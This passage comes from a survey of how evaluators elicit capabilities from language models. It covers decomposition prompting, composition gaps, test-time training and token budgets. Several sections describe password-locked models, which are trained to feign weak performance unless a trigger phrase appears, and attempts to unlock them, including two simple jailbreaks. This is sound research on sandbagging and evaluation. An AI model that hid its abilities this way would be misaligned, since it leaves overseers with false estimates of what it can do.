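The overall gain of 1.5 points is about 20 of 1,319 questions and could easily be chance. The six-point gain on the longest problems better fits the method's aim of solving problems harder than the exemplar, which has only two steps.

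Zhou's team tested the method on the questions with numerical answers in DROP, a reading test. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 73.4% on passages about football and from 74.8% to 82.5% on the others. The team attributes the gains to most DROP questions being trivial to divide. Dividing a GSM8K problem is harder, because the model has to work out which intermediate quantities it needs.

When the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed with least-to-most prompting. They acknowledge that dividing a math problem into parts one can solve essentially solves it. These successes therefore show that the model could carry out the steps, but not that it could find them. Decomposition exemplars also transfer poorly between subjects. A prompt that shows how to divide math word problems does not teach a model to divide a question such as "Did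 Aristotle use a laptop?"

### Decomposed prompting

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subproblem its own prompt. A decomposer, a language model prompted with example plans, chooses the next subquestion. Handlers answer the subquestions, and a controller, an ordinary program, passes text between the decomposer and the handlers.

To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space, the system works as follows:

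1. The decomposer receives the question and asks the splitting handler for the words. That handler is a model call with its own exemplars of splitting text, and it returns "Jack" and "Ryan".
2. The controller adds this result to the decomposer's prompt. The decomposer asks for the first letter of each word, and the controller makes one call per word. The results are "J" and "R".
3. The decomposer receives those letters and asks the joining handler to combine them with a space. The handler returns "J R".
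4. The decomposer writes a marker that ends the plan, and the controller gives the last result as the answer.

Least-to-most prompting sets all the subproblems at the start, whereas this decomposer generates each new question after receiving the previous result. Each handler receives only its own subquestion. Evaluators can improve one handler without changing the others, or replace it with a calculator or a search engine.

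Khot's team also divided a handler's task again when the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 had trouble finding the letter at a given position in a word. They split the task into two easier ones, listing the letters with their positions and then picking one from the list. With exemplars of three words, the system's accuracy stayed close to 100% on inputs of four and five words, while chain-of-thought prompting got noticeably worse as the inputs grew.

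To find out whether the more detailed procedure explained the gain, the team wrote the whole procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. This prompt did worse than the separate calls. The model had the same plan in both cases, so separating the steps must have helped it follow the plan.

The decomposer reverses a list by splitting it in half, calling itself to reverse each half, and joining the reversed halves in the opposite order. It keeps splitting until the pieces are short enough for an ordinary chain of thought. This let a weaker model, davinci-001, reverse longer lists than those in the exemplars, which it could not do with a chain of thought alone.

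Khot's team also reports gains in mathematics, from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith. These came from a second call that read the model's ordinary chain of thought and extracted the answer, not from dividing the problems. The usual rule looked for a number after the words "answer is", so it missed a correct solution that ended by saying someone needed 8 packs of gum to last 30 days. The extraction call raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten times as much as least-to-most prompting did, but it did so by correcting the scoring, without changing the reasoning.

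### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A wrong final answer does not show whether a model failed at planning or at an individual step. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) separated these failures using computer-generated logic problems whose proofs a program could check line by line.

Each problem gives a list of rules, such as "every cat is a carnivore", and a fact about one individual. The model has to decide whether a further statement is true or false, which takes one, three or five reasoning steps. Most of the analysis uses problems with invented words such as "wumpus", which the model could not answer from general knowledge. Saparov and He also added irrelevant rules, because without them text-davinci-002 could guess the answer almost perfectly from the wording.

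The model received eight exemplars with full proofs and answered 400 problems in each setting, using greedy decoding. A program translated each sentence of the output into a logical formula, then checked whether the sentence followed from earlier ones and whether it belonged to the reference proof.

On the five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the steps were valid by the rule of inference used in the exemplars, and 5.9% were invalid. Yet accuracy on five-step problems fell to about chance when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed. The first departure from the correct proof was most often a valid step that did not lead to the goal.

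In one problem, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot. It correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus, and could then use either the rule that dumpuses are not hot or the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. The first would have finished the proof, but the model used the second and continued along that branch until no more rules applied. It then made up a rule and eventually gave the wrong answer. Across the problems, the longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

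When the problems used real animals and true rules, accuracy was much higher and did not fall as the problems went from three steps to five, because the model could use general knowledge to skip some steps. A test based on familiar facts would therefore have hidden much of the planning problem.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on five-step problems with invented words. The first, a form of self-consistency that pooled 40 sampled proofs, scored 0.56, compared with 0.545 for the original method. On the problems it got wrong, the model tended to give the wrong proof a higher probability than the correct one, so searching for more probable outputs would not have helped either.

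The second remedy, described in an appendix, used exemplars that demonstrated depth-first search, in which the solver follows one branch, backs up when it fails and tries another. It scored 0.55. Neither remedy made a statistically significant difference, but each was tested on only 100 problems, which gives a standard error of about five points. The tests rule out a very large improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

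An evaluator could have raised the score by telling the model which rule to use at each fork, since the model could already do nearly everything else. But the experiment found that the model was bad at choosing the rule, and the higher score would have hidden that failure.

### The composition gap

Researchers measure a related failure by testing the parts and the whole separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, use tasks with two steps, such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a year of birth. If $f$ is the first step and $g$ is the second, the whole task is to get from $x$ to $g(f(x))$. The composition gap, which they call the compositionality gap, is

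$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{number of cases with both steps right and the whole wrong}}{\text{number of cases with both steps right}} .$$

Suppose a model can name the writer of each of 60 books and give each writer's birth year. If it gets the birth year right for only 36 of the books when given only the title, the gap is 40%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick gave each model ten exemplars with bare answers and used greedy decoding. On 18 tasks, which also included arithmetic and translation, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%. They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each:

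| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama than for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the last two rows, the second model is a reasoning model with a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens. The drop for o4-mini is large, although Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two models to show what caused it.

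The ordinary models in this test had to answer immediately, so despite their gaps, they might still have been able to combine the two facts in writing. The exemplars also did not state the task, so a model that saw only titles and years had to infer what connected them.

The researchers looked inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama for signs of the intermediate result. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, they could usually detect the antonym in the middle layers before the Spanish word appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they could not detect the director's name, even when the answer was right. The presence of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks. A model can apparently solve some two-part questions without going through the parts an evaluator would choose, so a correct answer does not prove that it combined them.

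### Testing whether the model reliably knows the parts

A model may answer each part of a problem correctly once by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies two checks before counting a failure as one of composition. The model must give consistent, correct answers about each fact when the wording changes, and it must answer each subquestion correctly on its own. The residual failure rate is the share of questions where the model passes both checks but still gets the whole question wrong.

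Their benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Some ask the model to put events in order, and others ask which events came after a given one or fell between two others. Each question depends on 2 to 11 facts, and the model has to answer from memory. The team tested open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with greedy decoding.

Models trained only to predict text almost never passed the checks, so their wrong answers say little about composition. Three models with further training recalled the facts about equally well but differed on questions that combined two of them:

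| Model | Stable recall of facts | Two-fact questions still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

Yu's team links the differences to training. Qwen3 was trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers, while DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. The models also have different base models, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. The samples are small, and the two Qwen models' scores differ by only three questions.

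Failures rose steeply with the number of facts. At depth 8, which also includes some questions with 11 facts, every model with a reportable result failed at least 75% of the questions that had passed the checks. But the prompt asked for only one to four short sentences of reasoning and limited the output to 512 tokens, which leaves little room to recall and compare eight dates.

With its reasoning mode on and up to 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B corrected 23 of 32 failures on the longer questions. Its residual failure rate fell to between 19% and 29% at depths 4, 6 and 8, compared with 57% to 92% in standard mode. Much of the apparent composition gap was therefore an elicitation gap, which a larger inference budget could close. Some of it remained, especially on questions about which events came after another, where the failure rate was still 53.1%, compared with 4.0% on ordering questions.

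Part of the original failure rate also came from scoring. The team reviewed 251 failures across models and attributed 70 of them (28%) to scoring or format problems in answers whose reasoning was largely correct.

Missing knowledge cannot explain the rest. In another test, the prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts it needed to answer questions about family relations, positions and numbers involving fictional entities. The model answered every subquestion correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but failed the combined question in most of those 36. The paper gives the failure rate as 88.9%, although its results for the separate tasks add up to 28 of 36, or 78%.

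Training helped mainly at the depths it covered. Reinforcement learning on questions at depths 2 and 4 cut Qwen2.5's failure rate at depth 4 from 69.8% to 24.5%, but at depth 8 only from 81.1% to 74.2%. A longer training run that included depth-8 questions cut the depth-8 failure rate to 36.0%, compared with 71.9% for a similar run without them. These results are more consistent with the model learning to handle particular depths than with a little training bringing out a general ability to combine facts that it already had.

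### Failures with the intermediate answers supplied

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for composition failures in harder mathematics. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each problem and its reference solution and write a roadmap of intermediate goals, or milestones, with their answers. The roadmap left out the final step that combines the results. They then tested other models in four ways:

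- on the original problem without help
- on the problem with the roadmap
- on the problem with the roadmap and every milestone answer
- on each milestone alone

Each test allowed eight attempts of up to 16,384 tokens, and one correct attempt counted as success. A problem counted as part of the composition gap if the model solved every milestone separately but failed the original problem at all three levels of help. This definition is stricter than Khandelwal and Pavlick's, because the model must fail even when it has the intermediate answers.

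The composition gap was the largest of five failure categories for all six models tested, which ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. It accounted for 33% to 48% of the 354 problem families (each a problem together with its milestones), depending on the model.

Those shares do not measure how common the gap is in mathematics generally, because the set was built from cases in which the parts were easier than the whole. The team selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all eight attempts, even though it had solved every milestone at least once.

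Grading errors also inflated the shares. A review by another language model attributed 22% to 29% of each model's composition failures to faults in the grading program, the answer format or the reference answers. Without those cases, the gap appeared in 24% to 37% of the families.

Two of the researchers also examined 100 problems that one of the 8-billion-parameter models had failed at every level of help. They judged that 50 of the failures were due to incomplete roadmaps, 26 to grading faults and only 18 to the model failing to combine the parts. The remaining six problems were too hard for the model or had a milestone that did not make sense on its own. The two researchers initially agreed on 67 of the 100 problems, so these counts are approximate.

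A closer check then ruled out most of the 18 supposedly genuine failures. The team gave Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one in the audit, those problems along with the roadmap and every milestone answer, and graded the outputs by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the problems had faulty reference answers, and one had a wrong milestone answer.

Because the models differ, this does not prove that the original model could have solved the same problems. But when the team reran the original model on the 18 problems, it also succeeded at least once on 11 of them. Eight failed attempts at a problem are weak evidence that a model can't solve it, because by the usual 5% standard they rule out only success rates above about 31%.

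At least one failure looks genuine. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones of one problem in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the full problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. Such failures exist, but the experiment established them much less firmly than the headline figure of 33% to 48% suggests.

The size of the composition gap also depends on how finely the evaluator divides a problem, because the same failure can count as a failure to combine parts under one roadmap and as a missing skill under another. The team had a second model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the families, with about seven tested milestones each instead of two. None of the 12 problems that had been in gpt-oss-20b's composition gap stayed there under the strict rule, mostly because the model now failed at least one milestone. A model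 with a 90% chance of solving each milestone has an 81% chance of solving both when there are two, but only a 48% chance of solving all seven.

### When the evaluator has supplied the plan

Wang's team also checked whether the roadmaps helped because of their content or just because they led the model to work in steps. The first column below gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained partly on milestones. The second gives results for Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 38 AIME competition problems it had failed in an earlier test.

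| Help in the prompt | Solved, of 354 | Solved, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong milestone answers | 119 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap with correct milestone answers | 140 | 15 |

General advice brought no gain on the main set, while the correct roadmap led to 27 more solved problems. Each of the six models solved 17 to 35 more problems with the roadmap than with the general advice. The gain came from the particular plan, which a stronger model had written after seeing the solution.

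Whether a decomposition reveals ability therefore depends on how much of the solution it contains:

| What the prompt supplies | Example | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to divide the problem | General advice in Wang's tests | The model can find a plan and carry it out |
| Exemplars of how to divide other problems | Least-to-most prompting on GSM8K | The model can plan a new problem after seeing the method |
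| A procedure for every problem of one kind | Letter joining and SCAN | The model can follow the procedure on new inputs |
| A plan for this problem | Wang's roadmaps and Zhou's hand-written decompositions | The model can carry out the steps and combine them |
| The plan and the intermediate answers | Wang's highest level of help | The model can combine the results |

The letter procedure is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt's sense for testing whether the model can join letters on request. Anyone could write the procedure without knowing the answer for a particular list, and it works for lists of any length. The same result would be poor evidence that the model can invent procedures. A roadmap based on the reference solution is much closer to Greenblatt's example of a dictionary in a translation prompt, at least when testing whether the model can solve the problem by itself.

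The relevant comparison also depends on who will use the model. An expert may already have a plan and need help only with the steps, so a test without an expert's plan would underestimate what that person could do with the model. An evaluator should supply one in that case. If the user is a beginner, or the model works alone, the model has to produce the plan itself during the test.

An evaluator can measure the difference by having the model write its own plan in one call and solve the problem from that plan in later calls. The evaluator then repeats the test with an expert's plan and the same inference budget. If the model does well only with the expert's plan, it mainly lacks planning ability. In the AIME test, Qwen3-8B solved 17 problems with roadmaps that GPT-5.4 had written, so reporting 17 as its unaided result would credit it with GPT-5.4's planning.

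## Testing prompts against capabilities known to be there

Suppose an evaluator raises a model's score from 30% to 50% by improving the prompt. The gain shows that the first prompt did not elicit all of the model's ability, but it does not show how much the second prompt still misses. With a better prompt, the model might reach 51% or 90%. To measure how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know.

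Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases of failed elicitation, so they built their own. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The score with the password is the target. If a model scores 5% without the password and 45% with it, a method that raises the 5% to 35% has recovered 30 of the 40 missing points, or three quarters.

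### How to lock an ability behind a password

To lock a model on the MATH benchmark, the team started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model specialised in mathematics. Its own solutions served as the strong answers. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that the team had first fine-tuned to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the problem. The team then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on both kinds of answer:

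$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\ \cup\ \{(p+x+p,\ y): y\sim\pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, $p$ is the password, and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the models that supply the answers. The password goes both before and after the problem.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained other text in its place, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to the password and not to extra text in general. The locked model solved about 3% of MATH problems without the password and about 45% with it.

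The team locked models on four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Solved examples used for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's programs |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a bug | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct options |

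The bug task has the least reliable scoring. GPT-4 inserted a mistake into a working program and explained it, and a model's explanation counted as correct if its similarity score against GPT-4's was high enough. The team set the threshold by labelling 50 explanations by hand. A program can check the answers to the other three tasks directly.

Locking, recovery and testing each used different problems, so a recovered model could not score well by repeating memorised solutions. All scores come from greedy decoding.

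### Recovering the ability with a few solved problems

The main recovery method was fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are solved problems the model trains on rather than exemplars in its prompt. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On MMLU, recovering most of it took a few hundred demonstrations.

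Greenblatt's team suggests that a long answer carries more information than an option letter and is harder to memorise. By a rough calculation, one choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 250 MMLU answers carry at most 500 bits. A single worked solution of 300 tokens carries about 300 bits if each token provides about one. The number of demonstrations therefore exaggerates the difference between the tasks.

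The team also trained on the one demonstration many times, trying 256, 512 and 1,024 repetitions and reporting whichever gave the highest average test score. Using test scores to choose the number of repetitions makes the results slightly optimistic, although the effect is probably small compared with a recovery of around 40 points.

Fine-tuning brought the scores close to the password level on every task except explaining bugs, where the demonstrations caused a large remaining gap. When the team trained the locked model on the strong model's explanations instead of the reference ones, the score came very close to the target. The strong model had received additional training that rewarded good explanations, and its answers were better than any the locked model learned to give by imitating the references.

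Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others. On MATH, demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra, or from a single level of difficulty worked as well as demonstrations from all areas. An evaluator who can solve only the easier problems could therefore recover a model's ability on the harder ones. Transfer between subjects varied more on MMLU. The team also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and training it on either task improved its performance on the other.

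This transfer still occurred when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker. When the team gave each MATH difficulty level a separate password, the model solved about 31% of problems without a password, probably because it could not easily tell the levels apart.

### When good demonstrations are not available

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often scored far below their own results with the password, and adding more of these answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety evaluations. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

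If evaluators lack good demonstrations but can check answers, they can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's team used a method it calls expert iteration, in which the locked model attempts 640 problems and then trains on 64 of the best answers. The team repeated this 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation, as long as the locked model gave some correct answers at the start.

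Results were worse on MATH when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves very few of those problems. Training failed when the locked model produced random tokens. This is because training cannot reinforce successes that never occur, which is also the issue in the dispute over reinforcement learning and base models. Fine-tuning first on just 16 solutions from a model of intermediate ability helped. Many of those solutions were wrong, but they gave the locked model a better starting point for finding correct ones.

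### Why exemplars did not unlock the models

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting and fine-tuning on the specific task as the two common ways to elicit dangerous capabilities. Locked models allow a direct comparison of the two, but the MMLU result is not evidence about the value of few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting failed there by design, because the team's MMLU prompts already contained a correct exemplar during locking and the model had learned to give weak answers after seeing one.

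The MATH result is more informative because the locking data contained no exemplars. Prompts with one to ten exemplars did not raise the score. With the password added, the model did well with the same exemplars, except when the prompt was so long that the software cut it off. Two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training, also failed, including one that told the model to start its answer with "Sure, here is". Guesses at the password worked only when they were almost identical to it.

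An evaluator using Wei's method would have reported a score of about 3% for this model, which can solve about 45% of the problems. But fine-tuning it on a single solved problem recovered most of that ability.

This comparison probably makes prompting look worse than it is on ordinary models. During locking, the model learned to give bad answers to thousands of prompts that lacked the correct password, many with unrelated text added, so it may have treated exemplars as more unrelated text. Greenblatt's team also calls its models a poor fit for judging prompting methods, because the team made no special effort to make them resist jailbreaks. A stronger prompting attack might have succeeded.

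### Training on the exemplars in the prompt

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) compared prompting ordinary models with training them on the same exemplars in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Test-time training temporarily updates a model's parameters using only data available at test time. The team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on BIG-Bench Hard, with ten random exemplars for each task.

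The method turns the exemplars into practice questions:

1. Remove one exemplar and put the other nine in a prompt.
2. Train the model to answer the removed one. The training also rewards correct predictions of the answers in the prompt.
3. Repeat this with different exemplars removed and the rest in different orders.
4. Test the updated model on new questions, then discard the update before the next task.

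The training changes only a small set of added parameters. These are the average scores over five random choices of exemplars, with greedy decoding:

| How the model uses the ten exemplars | Score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 40.9% |
| In the prompt | 50.5% |
| Training on each exemplar separately | 51.5% |
| Training on practice questions, one fixed order | 55.7% |
| Training on practice questions, many orders | 57.8% |

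The full method beat prompting by 7.3 points with the same ten exemplars, so prompting alone had not made full use of them. The standard errors average about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that gain, though it could explain the one-point gain from training on separate exemplars. How the exemplars are used in training therefore matters as much as the decision to train.

The benefit of test-time training depended heavily on the task. Of the 27 tasks, 12 scored at least two points higher than with prompting and two scored at least two points lower. Matching brackets had one of the largest gains. The score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, and the team notes that this task needs step-by-step computation. None of the exemplars contained a chain of thought, so the results do not show whether test-time training would beat few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

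The gain was larger on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on artificial puzzles. Test-time training and a voting procedure then raised its score from 18.3% to 47.1%, with two attempts allowed per puzzle.

Part of that gain came from information that was not in the exemplars. The team knew that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle preserves its rule, so it added copies changed in these ways to the training data. In a test with a smaller model, removing these copies cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Language models can also score well above 47.1%, as the paper lists a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the same set of puzzles.

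### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

When fine-tuning unlocks one of Greenblatt's models, the researchers know that the ability was already there. If fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score from 10% to 60%, the evaluator doesn't know whether the training revealed a latent capability or taught a new one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They count how much information a model takes from its training data that also helps on new questions. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example. With a base-2 logarithm, $\ell_i=-\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new questions after training, the excess description length for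 $n$ examples is

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Suppose two models learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 100 examples. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question, and end with no errors and a loss of zero. The first has to learn only whether the evaluator wants "yes" to mean true or false. Its loss is one bit on the first example and zero after that, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from one bit to zero over the 100 examples, so its EDL is about 50 bits. The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, but the first needed much less information.

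A single example can help a model a lot if the model already has several ways to respond. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one solved example is enough to show which kind of answer the evaluator wants. But if a new skill rests on ten separate concepts and each example shows one of them at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all.

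Answer formats complicate this measurement. After a few examples, a model may learn to start its responses with "The answer is", which quickly reduces its loss even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer. They also caution that their examples are simplified models of learning, and that EDL depends on the training method as well as the task.

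Experiments with real models support the same conclusion. *Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that one example is sometimes enough to reveal it. The tests covered several model families and tasks, including arithmetic and reading comprehension. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

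A related approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is enough to redirect abilities the model already has, but very little space to store a new one. The argument is weaker for the rest of the gain, which required many more parameters.

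Exemplars can also have an effect without any training. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran prompts with 16 exemplars through a model and saved its internal state at the last token. They later added that state to the model's calculations on new questions, with no exemplars in the prompt. Across 20 tasks and four models, this improved average performance by 11.4% over zero-shot prompting. When they used only states saved from mathematics prompts, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. The saved state contained no solution to the new questions, so the model must have supplied much of the ability itself, though the starting score of 2.6% may partly reflect unusable answer formats.

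Greenblatt's results give two more reasons to think that a little fine-tuning mostly reveals capabilities the model already has. Models trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B, so imitation cannot explain all of the improvement. Training on programming demonstrations also improved mathematics scores, although the demonstrations contained no solutions to mathematics problems.

None of this establishes how many examples it takes before training teaches a model a new capability rather than revealing one it already had. One training run can do both. An evaluator can get some indication of which is happening from how quickly the score rises and whether it also rises on problems unlike the demonstrations. A sharp rise after a few examples suggests a latent capability, while slow improvement over thousands suggests the model is learning something new.

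Whether fine-tuning on ten examples reveals an ability or teaches it matters more for some users than for others. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the ability either way. For users who can only write prompts, a score after fine-tuning may overstate what they can get the model to do.

### Whether artificial hiding is too easy to undo

The password lock on these models was created by fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may be unusually good at removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) supports this concern. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning changed a model's existing abilities very little. Even when a model appeared to have lost an ability, a small amount of further training on its original data restored it. This supports the view that fine-tuning reveals abilities, but also suggests that a password lock is superficial.

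Greenblatt and colleagues tested the concern by training small transformers, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the beginning. The models learned to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, but without the password they left the numbers unchanged for half of the 32 functions. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the task before the lock was added. It still took few demonstrations, which suggests that adding the lock afterwards was not the only reason the capability was easy to recover. But the task was far simpler than writing programs or solving MATH problems.

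The team also replaced the password with a change in the language and notation of the problems. One model answered mathematics problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with a different notation. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, although it had seen none during locking. The easy recovery therefore did not depend on using one particular sentence as the trigger.

A more serious difference from natural cases is that, in most of the tasks, the locked model had practised giving strong answers thousands of times, whenever the password was present. Fine-tuning only had to extend that behaviour to prompts without the password. An ordinary model may produce a good solution only rarely and may never have practised doing so on that kind of task. Greenblatt's team acknowledges that fine-tuning might then need many more demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning might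 find too few successes to reinforce.

Later papers express the same reservation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) advises caution about its own successes with fine-tuning, because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that a password-locked model had only partial resistance to prompting and none to further training. They argue that success on such an easy target is weak evidence for a method.

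A failure is more informative than a success, because if training on good demonstrations cannot unlock a model that has practised the right behaviour, it is unlikely to work on one that has not. This does not apply to prompting, because locking trains the model to answer badly under most prompts. Ten exemplars failed on MATH, but that does not show that exemplars would fail on an ordinary model. In Akyürek's tests, exemplars raised the average score by almost ten points.

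Greenblatt's team suggests several ways to make the test more realistic. Researchers could hide a behaviour that the original model produces only occasionally, or an ability that comes from combining simpler behaviours it learned separately. They could also generate the weak answers by prompting the strong model to act incompetently, instead of using a smaller model. In the meantime, the team recommends fine-tuning on good demonstrations, because even a small set can prevent large underestimates of a model's ability when it has a lock of this kind.

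## How evaluators elicit capability from models trained to reason

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out reasoning steps it might otherwise skip. Reasoning models write these steps without exemplars or instructions, so evaluators now put less effort into the prompt and more into the resources they give the model. Evaluators vary the number of tokens the model may use, its tools, the software that connects it to those tools, and the number of answers it may submit.

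Some commercial models no longer offer the older settings. According to *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 do not accept a temperature, top-p or top-k, or let users write the start of the model's answer. Fable 5 also returns an error when a user explicitly turns its reasoning off. An evaluator therefore cannot request greedy decoding from these models, begin their answers with Kojima's "Let's think step by step", or test Fable 5 with its reasoning turned off.

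Many newer tests use agents, which are models that work in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program, and software called a scaffold or harness carries it out and returns the result. One complete run is called a trajectory.

### Larger token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much larger budgets raise scores. The team, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. It added existing data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. All the models used the same simple type of scaffold, with three techniques:

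- **Larger budgets.** Each trajectory could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cybersecurity tests. The count includes everything the model reads and writes.
- **Context compaction.** When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. This let it keep working after it would have run out of room for more input.
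- **Repeated submission.** On the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory. If it kept submitting equivalent answers, the software ended the run.

On the main benchmarks, the team ran each model on each task ten times. In five runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer was saved. The table compares the score at the full budget with the score at the limit published evaluations typically use.

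| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
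| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are less precise than they look. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to about one and a half problems. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published 64,000-token limit counts only the model's output, while the study also counts input, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain.

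The gains in software engineering are small partly because the team measured them from the top of the published range of token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. The highest published limits are therefore nearly sufficient, but the lower ones miss a lot of capability.

To check whether a score had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how fast it was still rising at the limit:

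$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

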